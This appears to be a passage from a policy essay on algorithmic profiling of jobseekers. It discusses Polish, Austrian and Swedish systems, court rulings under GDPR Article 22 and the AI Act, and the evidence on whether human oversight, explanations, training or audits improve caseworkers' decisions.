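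Where Article 22 applies, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in another credit case, C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

The Court held that the company had to explain, in concise and intelligible terms, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. According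 to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the explanation must enable the customer to challenge the decision.

One sentence might have been enough for the 52-year-old man in profile III: "You had 61 points, and if you had said that you could start work immediately, you would have had 53 and been in profile II." He could then have explained about his mother. A counsellor could read that sentence aloud in ten seconds, but only if the software displayed it.

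### The Austrian algorithm in court

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, began developing a scoring system called AMAS in 2016. It used a statistical model to estimate how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. The inputs were age group, sex, nationality group, education, health restrictions, care duties, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered. AMAS then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. The model did not include motivation, debt, addiction or housing, which counsellors were supposed to consider themselves.

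The AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for counsellors from 1 January 2021. The data protection authority banned it before then, and the case went through three court rulings.

| Date | Body | Result | View of the counsellors' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Ban from January 2021 unless there was a proper legal basis | Internal guidelines can't rule out that some decisions rest on the score alone |
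| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Ban lifted | The guidelines leave the final decision to counsellors |
| December 2023 | Verwaltungsgerichtshof | Judgment overturned and case sent back | The score may be decisive despite guidelines and training |
| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Ban lifted again | Counsellors have a real influence on the result |

The authority had argued that interviews were so short that counsellors might simply adopt the score. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court considered this irrelevant because it was deciding only whether the processing was lawful, not whether the AMS made sure that its staff used the system properly. A well-written guideline was therefore almost enough to satisfy the court.

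The Verwaltungsgerichtshof took a different view after the SCHUFA ruling. It accepted that guidelines and training might show that counsellors didn't rely exclusively on AMAS, but held that the score could still mainly determine a person's group. The lower court had not established which other factors counsellors considered or how much weight they gave them, so it had to examine the question again. If AMAS did count as an automated decision, it would need a legal basis. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found none in the law governing the AMS, though it left open whether one existed elsewhere.

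On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* quotes the court's finding that counsellors were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in individual cases. Counsellors always interviewed the jobseeker first. They could read an explanation of how AMAS had classified the person, and each regional office had someone who could check a doubtful result. The software could not overwrite a counsellor's correction. Offices also monitored corrections so they could step in if a counsellor routinely accepted the score.

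Austrian counsellors therefore had reason to worry about correcting the score too little, while the warning in the Polish software gave counsellors there reason to worry about making any correction.

This makes the Austrian safeguards considerably better on paper, but it is less clear that the court established how counsellors used the score. PPC Land quotes the court as seeing "no indications" that counsellors would treat AMAS as decisive, given the guidelines and controls. The site reports no figure for how often counsellors corrected the score. Compulsory use never began, so the court was largely predicting how they would behave. A court could have made a similar prediction in early 2014 about Poland, where counsellors also had the final say, with a handbook on when to use it, but a year later they were changing 0.58% of profiles.

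There seems to have been no later ruling in the case. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but that the authority could still try an extraordinary one. It also says the ruling supports the continued use of AMAS, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all the AMAS data and that the project is over.

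### How Polish profiling ended

Polish profiling also ended after a court case, but the court did not examine the counsellors' role. Poland's human rights ombudsman took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled on 6 June 2018 (K 53/16).

The Polish constitution requires an act of parliament to set the rules for collecting information about people. The Act on employment promotion instead let the minister specify by regulation what information profiling would use, and the Tribunal held that this was unconstitutional. It did not rule that the points were unfair or that counsellors followed them too readily.

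Parliament could therefore have fixed the problem by moving the 15 factors from the regulation into the Act, without changing the formula, the cut-offs or the five-minute interviews. Instead, a later government abolished profiling in 2019.

The GDPR began to apply less than two weeks before the Tribunal's ruling, so profiling ended before anyone tested it under Article 22 as the Court now interprets it. It would probably have failed, because the profile determined what help a person could get and counsellors accepted at least 96% of the recommendations. Authorisation by law would have been a defence only if the law also protected jobseekers' rights, including the right to contest the result, but Polish law gave them no appeal.

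Counsellors had plenty of influence, because they chose 16 of the 24 answers, and the ministry might also have used this in its defence. That would have been awkward, since the ministry had introduced profiling to reduce this kind of personal judgment. The defence might also have failed, because the test under the SCHUFA ruling is how strongly the outcome follows the score, and a person can influence the inputs without having any say in how the software turns them into a score.

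### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 avoids some of the difficulty with the word "solely", because it also covers systems that only advise a person. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose.

Two entries on the list are relevant here. The employment entry covers software for recruiting and managing workers, such as a program that filters job applications or helps decide on promotions. The public services entry covers systems that authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A tool that sorts unemployed people by the help they can get is more likely to belong under public services than employment. Neither entry mentions child-welfare screening.

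A provider can sometimes claim an exemption for a listed system that only does preparatory work for a human decision. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, so an agency can't avoid the rules by calling a profiling score a mere starting point.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it, however, and teaching the flight-simulator students about such errors only partly helped.

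Article 26 of the AI Act applies to the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. An employment office would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work. It would also have to tell jobseekers that it was using the system. The article does not specify how much time a counsellor should have for each case. Levitina criticises both the GDPR and the AI Act for requiring a human but specifying too little about how good the human's review has to be.

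Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a counsellor made the final choice.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind employment offices or their suppliers. For the listed systems, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

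Even then, the Act would probably not cover the Polish formula. It defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A team of officials chose the points in the Polish formula, and the software added them up. A model that learns its weights from data is much more likely to count as AI.

The table shows roughly where this leaves a jobseeker who wants an explanation.

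| How the score works | The office mostly follows it | Counsellors have real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Points chosen by officials | Right to an explanation under the GDPR | No specific right under either law |
| Model that learned from data | Right to an explanation under the GDPR | Right to an explanation under the AI Act, if the system is high-risk |

The result in the top right-hand box is strange, because an office that uses a simple formula and gives its counsellors real influence may owe the jobseeker less of an explanation than one whose counsellors accept every score. The jobseeker could still use the GDPR's general right of access to get a copy of the data the office holds about him, including the answers his counsellor ticked. National law may also require the office to give reasons.

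### Could a counsellor with five minutes pass?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) sets out what effective oversight needs. The paper is not a legal interpretation and would not bind a court, but it is useful for testing the Polish arrangement because it covers systems with fixed rules as well as AI and uses Polish profiling as one of its examples.

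The paper adopts four conditions from earlier research. The table applies them to a Polish counsellor before the court case over the formula.

| Condition | Polish counsellor |
|---|---|
| She has the means to intervene and override | Yes, with a written justification |
| She has the information to understand and evaluate the result | No, because she had neither the points nor an error rate |
| She is free to override when appropriate | Only partly, because some managers discouraged or even prohibited it |
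| Her intentions fit the task | Uncertain, because bonuses and caseloads pulled the other way |

The fourth condition depends on management as well as on the employee's character. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but managers wanted large numbers issued, and many went out without a proper review.

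A Polish counsellor clearly met only the first condition. If Article 14 applied, the lack of information would also be a problem under it, because she could not understand the limits of a tool whose accuracy nobody had measured.

The EDPS also says that staff need enough time, and that the amount depends on the task. Judging whether a driver in a photograph is breaking the law, for example, takes longer than checking that the photograph shows someone driving. Profiling was closer to judging whether the driver is breaking the law. With half an hour, the counsellor could have learned more about the man, but she still could not have seen which of his answers mattered to his score. With five minutes and the points table, she might have noticed that he was two points over the cut-off and asked him why he couldn't say when he could start.

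The paper recommends that training cover how a system works, what its limits are and how it has failed in real cases. The Polish handbook explained the procedure, but it could hardly have included examples of wrong profiles, because the ministry had not looked for any.

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests presuming that the process is automated, so the agency would have to treat the system as if it operated on its own. This seems a sensible default, because the agency, not the jobseeker, has the data on overrides and outcomes. It would also have changed the burden of proof in Austria, where the lack of evidence that counsellors deferred to the score helped the AMS.

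### A rule that covers advice from the start

In Canada, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and has been revised since, applies to technology that assists an official's judgment as well as technology that replaces it. A federal department therefore can't avoid the directive by showing that its staff have real influence over decisions.

The department must first complete a questionnaire that rates the system's likely impact from level I to level IV, and publish the results. It must give clients a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached a decision, and the requirements become stricter at higher levels. At levels III and IV, a person has to make the final decision.

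A jobseeker who was refused a course would therefore not have to prove that the score was decisive before asking for an explanation. But for the systems with the greatest impact, the directive relies on the same safeguard as the Polish law did, a person with the final say. It is also a policy for federal departments, so it doesn't apply to the provincial agencies that handle most child-protection cases.

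## Would explanations, training or institutional checks work better?

Canada's directive and the Polish law both give a person the final say. In his 2022 survey, Green asked whether people can do what such rules expect of them. He collected 41 documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms and sorted them by what they require. Most were laws and bills, but he also included official guidance, court rulings and manuals.

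| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automation | 20 | The GDPR |
| Stress that staff keep their discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's account of its screening tool |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

Green thinks all three approaches fail. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because a person usually makes the final decision in courts and child protection. Many of these laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but by then the decision may already have harmed them, and asking takes time and knowledge.

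Discretion helps only if staff can tell when the software is wrong. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, tend to override recommendations to release defendants, which has raised detention rates.

None of the documents that require "meaningful" input defines it. They suggest that the person should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand it and should consider everything else that is relevant. Green replies that judges already have the freedom to disagree and tend to use it badly. An algorithm can also make it harder to consider everything else, because it can change what people pay attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight than they otherwise would have.

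Green concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He seems right to say "mostly": he acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners caught many faulty scores, and in the later child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills, workers with access to predictions made better decisions. But these workers had their own information to check the score against, which many policies don't ensure.

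His other finding is that putting a human in the process makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame for it onto the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to buy the software.

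### Making the agency prove its case

Green would require the agency to show that its system works before anyone uses it. In the first of two stages, the agency publishes a written justification. It must rule out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the system was, and many campaigners put predictive policing in this category. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on rigorous tests for that task and on openness about the code and data.

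| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

The Polish profiling system would belong in the top right-hand box, because the ministry had never tested the system's predictions and the decision depended on details such as a sick mother or the lack of a bus.

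If staff will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test the two together. Green suggests testing first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the staff who will use the tool, and monitoring those staff after the launch. Even an accurate algorithm can lead to poor results when staff use it. The Fribourg caseworkers had useful predictions but spent their extra effort on the people who needed it least.

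In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version takes those comments into account, as American federal agencies do for regulations.

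Spatola cites a brief on Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, which are introducing institutional checks such as inventories of government AI systems, impact assessments and central oversight. These states are also introducing requirements for human review, the safeguard that Green distrusts.

Testing may cost too much for a small town that buys software from a vendor and has nobody who can design an experiment. But a large agency can often test a tool cheaply with data it already has. The Polish ministry could have waited a year and used the employment offices' records to see which people in its test sample had found work. Green's experiments with the public are also cheap, but the participants have no supervisor and no queue of clients, so they may behave quite differently from counsellors.

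Delay can also do harm. Fewer children ended up in hospital with injuries in Grimon and Mills's trial, so spending a year reviewing such a tool could allow injuries that it would have prevented. But nobody could have known about this benefit without the trial. A sensible compromise would be to let an agency run a limited trial while the public review continues.

It is harder to decide what to do when a system changes after approval. The Polish ministry changed the planned size of the profiles in 2015 without telling parliament. Requiring a new vote for every such change would prevent an agency from responding quickly to a budget cut, but if no change needs a vote, the system in use may no longer be the one the public approved.

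Democratic approval also depends on what the approving body sees and wants. The Polish parliament passed the profiling law without seeing the formula. Dutch politicians demanded a tough line on benefit fraud and might well have approved a risk model meant to deliver it.

Approval can't settle individual cases. Even if a council establishes that a score is right for 85% of people, the counsellor still has to decide what to do about the man in front of her. Green does not propose removing human judgment, but he would require evidence that it helps, which raises the question of what a counsellor would need to know to judge well.

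### The formula, the reason and the error rate

A counsellor who asks for an explanation may want to know the formula, why this person got this score, or when the tool tends to be wrong. She can find the formula in the published Polish points table, and she can see why the 52-year-old man got his result by checking his answers against it. But she still doesn't know whether people who have to arrange care for a parent really take longer to find work. Finding that out would require comparing scores with outcomes.

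The Swedish employment service explained its recommendations but left all these questions largely unanswered. In *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) examined the tool whose overrides Rambjer studied, using documents, agency emails and 15 interviews with managers and staff. The tool estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. It uses a neural network, a model whose many interacting calculations even experts struggle to follow. The agency trained it on 1.1 million jobseeker profiles.

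The next step is much simpler. The software combines the estimate with the length of unemployment and uses cut-offs to classify the jobseeker as too near the labour market for the support programme, suitable for it, or too far away. The agency sometimes moves the cut-offs, partly to fit its budget, so a jobseeker could be "too far away" in March and "suitable" in April although nothing in his life had changed. The agency didn't tell caseworkers or jobseekers that the cut-offs existed.

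Caseworkers saw a ranked list of the ten factors that supposedly mattered most in each case, while jobseekers saw only four. One letter listed the person's length of unemployment, unemployment history, city of residence and working time, but didn't show whether each had raised or lowered the estimate. "One cannot really figure out why one got that decision," a caseworker told researchers (in translation).

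The list could also be wrong. The software always put length of unemployment first, regardless of how much it had affected the prediction. It ranked the other factors with a method called LIME, which builds a simple model to imitate the neural network on similar cases and then checks which factors matter in that model. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction.

*Too Far Away from the Job Market*, an analysis of the agency's letters, gives the example of a 50-year-old man who lost his job two weeks ago. The network estimates his chance of finding work at 40%, lower than if he were younger. But because he lost his job so recently, the software classifies him as too near the labour market to need the programme. His letter would list age among the main reasons for this classification, even though his age made it less likely.

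The analysis contrasts this with a letter from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about a cut in sickness benefit. The letter states that the recipient no longer qualifies for half compensation because they have worked 24 hours a week, which is more than half-time, for more than three months. Unlike the words "city of residence", this reason gives the recipient something to check and object to if it is wrong.

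The agency did measure how often the tool was right, but it didn't give caseworkers the results. Berman and colleagues report these figures:

| Jobseekers | Tool correct | Random classification correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68% | 57% |
| Young people | 56% | 44% |
| Over 50 | 71% | 60% |
| Born in Sweden | 61% | 48% |
| Born abroad | 73% | 67% |
| With disabilities | 81% | 80% |

The tool added least for people with disabilities, for whom it was barely better than chance. Most of them were still out of work after six months, so a guess that they needed support was usually right. This makes the tool look most reliable for this group, and a caseworker who saw only the 81% might trust it most there.

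For young people, the tool identified only 47% of those who were still unemployed six months later. Combined with its other error rates, this implies that when it classified a young person as needing no support, it was wrong more than six times in ten. The budget explains part of this. Classifying every jobseeker as needing support would have been right 82% of the time, but the agency could not pay to support them all. Still, a caseworker who knew the error rate for young people would have had a good reason to look again at a young client classified as needing no support.

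She also couldn't see how close a case was to the cut-off. Two long-term unemployed people with estimated chances of finding work of 5% and 45% would both count as too far away, although the second was just short of the cut-off. Berman and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers the estimate, but point out that the agency hasn't published any evidence that people with an estimate of 45% find work about 45% of the time.

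### Do explanations improve decisions?

In the experiments that Green reviews, explanations didn't help people make better use of predictions, and often made them trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, trust rose even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

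These experiments date from 2021 or earlier, but later work points in a similar direction. In Selten and colleagues' 2023 experiment, explanations did not persuade Dutch police officers to follow a recommendation that went against their intuition. Explanations made people too trusting in some studies and made no difference to sceptics in another. They did not help people in either case tell good recommendations from bad ones.

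This is less surprising given that the explanations mostly described the model or the reasons for a particular output. Such reasons aren't evidence that the output is wrong. A counsellor who learns that a man was put in profile III because of his age and address may find this plausible and stop looking for errors.

Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task without it and people have a reason to check. The Polish points table might have met the first condition, since a counsellor can see in seconds that one answer added 8 points and ask the man what he meant, but nobody tested this. The Swedish list of ten factors did not meet it, because it gave the worker nothing to check.

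The experiments also measured how well the person making the decision used the explanation. A jobseeker may use it better because he knows his own life. He can spot a wrong address in his record, for example, while a counsellor would have no reason to doubt it. The results are therefore a good argument against relying on explanations to make counsellors vigilant, but only a weak one against giving explanations to jobseekers.

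### Simpler models and the fear of gaming

An agency can also make a score easier to explain by using a simpler model. The Swedish agency tested a linear model, which was right 66% of the time, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models, which was right 74% of the time. The neural network was right 68% of the time. The comparison is rough because the simpler models predicted how long someone would be unemployed, while the network predicted whether they would have a job after six months. Still, it gives no sign that the agency gained accuracy by using a model nobody could follow.

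Denmark's employment service used a decision tree with only five variables. If a jobseeker was not confident of finding work, the tree put the risk of continued unemployment at 83%, whatever the other answers. A caseworker could show a client the whole tree and the path that led to the client's score.

The drawback of explaining the formula to jobseekers is that they would then know what to say. The Swedish agency refused to give Berman and colleagues details of its model, partly because it feared that people would manipulate the inputs. A manager there also preferred recorded data to information the agency would have to ask jobseekers for. In Denmark, however, jobseekers' own estimates of how long they would be unemployed were the most predictive factor in a statistical model. An agency may therefore lose its best information if it refuses to ask jobseekers, but they may stop answering honestly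 if it also publishes the formula.

The fear that jobseekers will game answers like these is reasonable, and some in Poland did exploit the published formula. But much of the Swedish model's information, such as age, education and unemployment in the postal area, came from official records. Knowing the formula wouldn't let jobseekers change their age. They could move or take a course, but taking a course that makes them more employable isn't gaming the system.

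Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent gaming either. The Polish questionnaire circulated on the internet, and experienced caseworkers in Wisconsin taught new ones how to raise a payment.

An agency could reduce the risk by basing the formula on facts it can verify and leaving the counsellor to judge attitudes, as Austria's AMAS did with motivation. This might reduce accuracy only slightly. When the Swedish agency added caseworkers' ratings of motivation and social skills to a simple model, the predictions did not improve. The formula would no longer include the jobseeker's own estimate, but the counsellor could still ask for it and take it into account.

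Berman and colleagues also recommend letting jobseekers and caseworkers ask "what if" questions, such as "What if the person moved to Stockholm?" Answering one only requires running the software again with one input changed. With the Polish formula, people could have used such questions to find the answer that produced the profile they wanted, so the approach is safer where the inputs are facts.

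### Assistants based on language models

Some welfare agencies now also use chatbots built on large language models, AI systems that write text in reply to questions. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from AUTO-WELF, a research project in eight European countries, includes them in its account of welfare automation. Such a tool might answer a caseworker's questions about benefit rules or draft a letter without scoring anyone.

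The most useful evidence about these assistants comes from trials that measure accuracy, because a caseworker may find a fluent wrong answer just as helpful as a correct one. The benefit that *Due Process on Hold* reports applies to accurate chatbots, so the overall effect depends on how often they are right:

accuracy with the assistant = a × g + (1 − a) × b

Here a is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, g is how often the caseworker is right when the assistant is right, and b is how often she is right when it is wrong. Suppose she gets 60% of questions right on her own, 90% when the assistant is right and 30% when it is wrong. An assistant that is right 85% of the time would raise her accuracy to 81%. One that is right half the time would leave it at 60%, and a less accurate one would lower it.

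The value of b may also fall over time, if Spatola is right that reliance makes people worse at spotting errors. A week-long trial could therefore make an assistant look better than it would after a year. Showing the relevant passage of the rules beside the assistant's answer might help, since reading one paragraph is easier than searching a manual. A trial should test whether caseworkers read the passage.

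An automated assistant that summarises interviews would raise the problem of inputs again. If it summarised a man's account of his mother's illness as "not available for work", it would make the choice that a Polish counsellor made when she ticked a box. A counsellor using the assistant would have to compare the summary with what the man said, preferably while he was still in the room.

### What an agency could change in the office

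More time is the most obvious remedy for a four-minute interview. Ten extra minutes for each of a Polish counsellor's 234 clients would have taken 39 hours, or about one working week. That is a lot for an overloaded office, but little compared with the almost two years that a mistake could keep a man in the wrong profile.

*Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken* (2014), a report from the Swedish government research institute IFAU, found that many caseworkers saw little benefit in an earlier assessment tool and also complained of too little time and unclear instructions. But the Swedish and Polish studies did not vary the length of interviews, so they can't show how many errors an extra ten minutes would prevent. A counsellor who still has no points table or error rate might have a longer conversation and still accept the same profile.

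Agencies can also make it as easy to reject a score as to accept it. With the newer Swedish tool, a caseworker who wanted to override a refusal had to contact a special working group. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, some caseworkers were reluctant to do this because the group rarely allowed exceptions. The agency could instead ask for a one-line reason for every decision and review a random sample of both acceptances and overrides.

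This would probably produce more overrides, but not necessarily good ones, since Swedish caseworkers did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. Managers would also have to make clear that the rules had changed. IFAU found that local managers thought caseworkers gave the earlier tool's result more weight than the caseworkers said they did.

The evidence is better for asking workers to make a preliminary decision before they see the score. Green cites experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which this improved how people used an algorithm. Deciding first takes little time and leaves a record of the counsellor's initial judgment. But it doesn't guarantee that the agency will use its resources better, because the Fribourg caseworkers also gave their own estimate first.

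Training helped only partly in the flight simulator, where it reduced one of the two kinds of error. Counsellors would probably benefit more from learning which clients the tool gets wrong than from learning that automation bias exists. The Swedish agency gave caseworkers a document explaining, for example, that less education moves a person further from the labour market. It would have been more useful to tell them how often the tool turned down young people who then stayed unemployed.

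An agency could test whether staff notice errors by giving them cases with planted mistakes. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly. Allegheny County got such a test by accident when its database returned zeros, which revealed the kind of error its screeners tended to miss. A planned test could use fictional clients so that no family would be harmed.

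If 200 counsellors each handled five such cases, the agency would have 1,000 results, enough to show which kinds of error staff tend to miss. Five cases are too few to judge any one counsellor, and judging her on them would give her another reason to be afraid. The agency should also ask each counsellor in confidence whether she noticed the mistake, because she may have seen it and let it pass. The Allegheny evidence shows what such a test can reveal, but not that running one makes staff more careful.

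None of this helps if the answers entered into the software are wrong. To check them, an agency could have two counsellors fill in the questionnaire from the same recorded interview. If one ticks "too much competition" for a homeless man and the other ticks "lack of job search skills", the list of answers needs changing. The agency could also compare a sample of the records on screen with the original files, which would probably have exposed Allegheny's zeros earlier. Audits like these are good at finding faults, but they help only if the agency then fixes them.

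Appeals can find errors that an audit misses, because the jobseeker knows things that aren't in any file. Green warns that appeals put the work on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means to pursue one. The Swedish agency made appealing harder by sending written reasons for a refusal only to jobseekers who asked for them. An agency can also learn from appeals which errors recur, but it shouldn't treat the number of appeals as an error rate, because jobseekers who have never heard of profile III are unlikely to appeal against it.

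### Designing with counsellors and jobseekers

The people who use a tool may want something quite different from what its designers intend. At the Wisconsin child-welfare agency, Saxena and Guha found that caseworkers got more use out of a simple tool that tracked a few variables over time than out of one that predicted an outcome. With the simpler tool, they could see how a case was changing and draw their own conclusions.

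AUTO-WELF recommends requiring public bodies to involve caseworkers and citizens' representatives in the design of automated systems. It also proposes an ombudsman for algorithms in each EU country and a public European register of the systems that welfare agencies use. The register would include simple systems that the AI Act doesn't cover, so it would list a points formula like the Polish one. These recommendations are based on fieldwork and workshops, and the project did not test whether they lead to better decisions.

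Poland's experience suggests that involving staff may not be enough. The office employees on the design team wanted fewer people to be entitled to help, and no jobseekers took part. A jobseeker might have asked why there was no box for homelessness.

*Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, by Scott, Wang and colleagues, describes an October 2021 workshop in Berlin where 13 unemployed migrants, most of them refugees, discussed what they wanted from an employment office. They wanted contact with a person, real guidance about the labour market, and a counsellor who saw them as more than a list of deficits. They did not object to profiling as such, provided that the office used it to give each person better guidance and not to deny anyone help.

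The 13 participants can't represent all jobseekers, and they were on an 18-month training course that the employment service paid for, so they had already received the kind of help that a Polish profile could rule out. But the condition they set is practical. If the Polish score had only suggested which courses to discuss first, an error would have wasted a few minutes of the 52-year-old man's interview, and he could still have asked about welding. Scott and colleagues concluded from the workshop that small adjustments to the software would not be enough and that the role of employment services had to change.
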